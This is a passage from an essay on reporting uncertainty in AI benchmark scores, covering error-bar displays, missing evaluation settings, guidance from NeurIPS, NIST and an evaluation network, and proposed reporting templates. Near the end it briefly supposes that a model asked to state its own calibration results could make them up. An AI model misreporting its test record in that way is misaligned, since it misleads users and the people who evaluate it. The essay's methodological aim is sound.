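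Any bar with a hard end also leads people to treat values just inside it as possible and values just outside it as impossible. Arawjo cites 2014 experiments by Correll and Gleicher in which people drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, whose colour fades beyond the 95% interval. They did equally well with violin plots, whose width shows the distribution. For AI scores, Arawjo proposes a simpler gradient, which those experiments did not test. It is solid across the 95% interval, fades to 20% opacity at the end of the 99% interval and nearly disappears at 99.9%. For 174 right answers out of 198, a gradient based on the basic formula would be solid from about 83% to 92% and nearly invisible by about 80% at the lower end and 96% at the upper end.

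### What developers and evaluators publish

Most published AI scores lack information much more basic than the shape of a distribution. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The abstract reports 101,843 results and the main text 101,955, so "about 102,000" would have been safer.

Of the results checked, 96.5% lacked some of the minimum information needed to run the test again. A result here means one model's score on one benchmark by one metric. For an ordinary benchmark, the minimum was only the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output, while for agents it also included a few extra items. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. The outside evaluators had reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers had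 reported none.

The benchmarks were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information that Reuel and colleagues looked for, such as its purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. Without this information, readers can't tell what a score is supposed to measure, even if it is reported with an uncertainty interval.

Outsiders can rarely check one score against another, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases (94 of 181). Among all combinations with more than one reporting party, that share was only 7.2%.

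The 5% threshold does not account for sampling, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. If a model like the one in the running example took the same 50-question test twice, its scores would differ by more than 5 points about one time in eight by chance alone. On a test with 10,000 questions, a 2-point gap would be strong evidence of a cause other than chance.

Error bars have become more common in developers' charts, but Arawjo finds that they usually show standard errors and often lack a clear label. Google DeepMind reported results for a mathematics system as accuracy plus or minus a standard error. Scale AI labels the margins on its leaderboard only as a "range". METR, a nonprofit evaluator, labels its 95% intervals, but the bars are so faint that they are hard to see. Arawjo also cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used any statistical test.

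Anthropic doesn't always report uncertainty. Its table of scores for Claude Fable 5.2 had no uncertainties, while another set of results had error bars "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo points out that readers can't tell from this description whether the bars are standard errors or intervals. A bigger ambiguity is whether Anthropic resampled only the model's attempts at each problem. If it did, the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. In the earlier example with five runs per question, such bars would be about a quarter as wide as a claim about new questions requires.

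### What existing guidance asks for

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, gives the most specific guidance in a checklist that authors complete. They state whether they report suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. They also explain what variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist allows bars of one standard error if they are labeled, but discourages symmetrical bars that extend to impossible values, such as an accuracy of 106%.

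Government guidance is newer and voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. (AI 800-3 is a separate NIST report on statistical models.) The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. It is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also asked for comments from people who use evaluation reports, such as business leaders and procurement specialists.

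*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on automated tests. It recommends running several trials per question, calculating how many questions are needed, checking automated graders against human judgements and keeping full logs. Its only sentence on reporting uncertainty recommends "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals", and appears in a list of common problems to look for when debugging an evaluation. The document explicitly excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

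That leaves evaluators free to choose between forms that differ in width by a factor of two, and the document doesn't advise them on labelling. Its advice on tuning can also increase the uncertainty. It suggests adjusting prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the questions and calculating the final score from the remaining 20% to 30%. This prevents evaluators from tuning the test to the answers, but a quarter of a 198-question benchmark is only about 50 questions, so the standard uncertainty from sampling would double from 2.3 points to 4.6. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls these shares a rule of thumb. On a small benchmark, tuning on other questions of the same kind would be better.

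### Two proposed templates

The templates below are proposals. Each field has support from an experiment or a standard, but nobody has tested either template as a whole.

The one for an evaluation report uses the invented Model X, with a second model called Model Y that got 168 of the 198 questions right:

| Field | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| What the score estimates | Accuracy on difficult science questions like those in GPQA-Diamond | JCGM requires a description of the measurand |
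| Score and range | 87.9% (about 95% range: 82.1% to 93.7%, k = 2) | A range costs little trust (van der Bles and colleagues), and JCGM requires k |
| Covered by the range | Choice of questions, randomness in answers, prompt and settings | The NeurIPS checklist asks what error bars capture |
| Not covered | Mistakes in the answer key, later changes to the model | JCGM asks for enough detail to re-evaluate the result |
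| Test | 174 of 198 right, one run, 10 November 2026 | Miller recommends giving the number of questions |
| Settings | Model version, prompt, temperature, output limit, software | Nearly all results lack some of these (Reuel and colleagues) |
| Comparison | 3.0 points above Model Y (95% range for sampling: −1.7 to 7.7) | Miller recommends reporting the difference and its uncertainty |
| Data | Link to the answer and mark for every question | The network's document asks evaluators to keep full logs |

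For a model's numerical answer, the template is:

> The figure is about **[estimate]**, with a roughly **[90]%** chance that the true figure is between **[low]** and **[high]**. **[These inputs]** come from **[source]**, and **[these other inputs]** are guesses. In tests on **[number]** similar questions, ranges like this one contained the true figure **[number]** times. The most useful way to check the answer is to **[step]**.

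A completed answer might read:

> I estimate the cost at about $3,000, with a roughly 90% chance that the true cost is between $2,000 and $4,500. I took the size of the flat from your message and guessed the price per square metre. In tests on 200 similar questions, 178 of the ranges I gave contained the true figure. You could check this estimate by getting a quote from a local painter.

The template rounds the estimate because extra digits can make it more persuasive than it should be. It gives the chance in a full sentence because Warren and colleagues' interviewees understood a bare percentage in many different ways. The interviewees also wanted to know what a confidence figure was based on, so the template separates sources from guesses.

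The test results matter most, since the ranges that models give are often too narrow. The developer has to supply these results, because a model could otherwise make them up. If nobody has tested the ranges, the answer should include that fact instead. Villavicencio and colleagues found that some displays of uncertainty discourage checking. The suggestion to check elsewhere is meant to counter this, but whether it would help is unknown.

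### What these practices cost

Reporting a range with every score can clutter a table. With ten models and 15 benchmarks, adding both ends of each range would turn 150 numbers into 450. Usually, one extra row giving a single uncertainty for each benchmark is enough. On a 198-question test, the expanded uncertainty from sampling is between 4.3 and 5.7 points for any score from 80% to 90%, so "± 5" can cover a whole column of such scores. The full ranges can go in an appendix.

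Evaluation Cards similarly offers a plain-language summary for most readers and the technical settings for those who want them. A five-part answer for every number in a chat would be tiresome, so the template makes sense mainly when the user will act on the estimate.

The number of extra runs needed depends on what the interval covers. Sampling uncertainty can be estimated without any, but measuring the effect of prompts takes many more runs, such as the 20 in the earlier example with five prompts and four runs of each. An evaluator who can't do that many can use limits from someone else's tests, as in the worked budget.

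A more serious objection is that a published interval may cover only sampling error and give readers false confidence. In the example with an imperfect automated grader, the sampling formula gives about ± 5 points, but the uncertainty after correcting for the grader's mistakes is ± 13. Few readers would suspect a problem, since people in van der Bles and colleagues' experiment paid little attention to an interval's width. The interval could even make the score more persuasive by suggesting that someone has worked out the uncertainty carefully.

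Readers who see 87.9% without an interval may assume that the uncertainty is almost zero. A partial interval is better than none if it is clearly labelled as partial, as in "± 5 points from sampling alone; grading errors not included". I'm not sure that an unlabelled one is. An experiment could settle this by showing people the same score with no interval, an unlabelled partial interval and a labelled partial interval.
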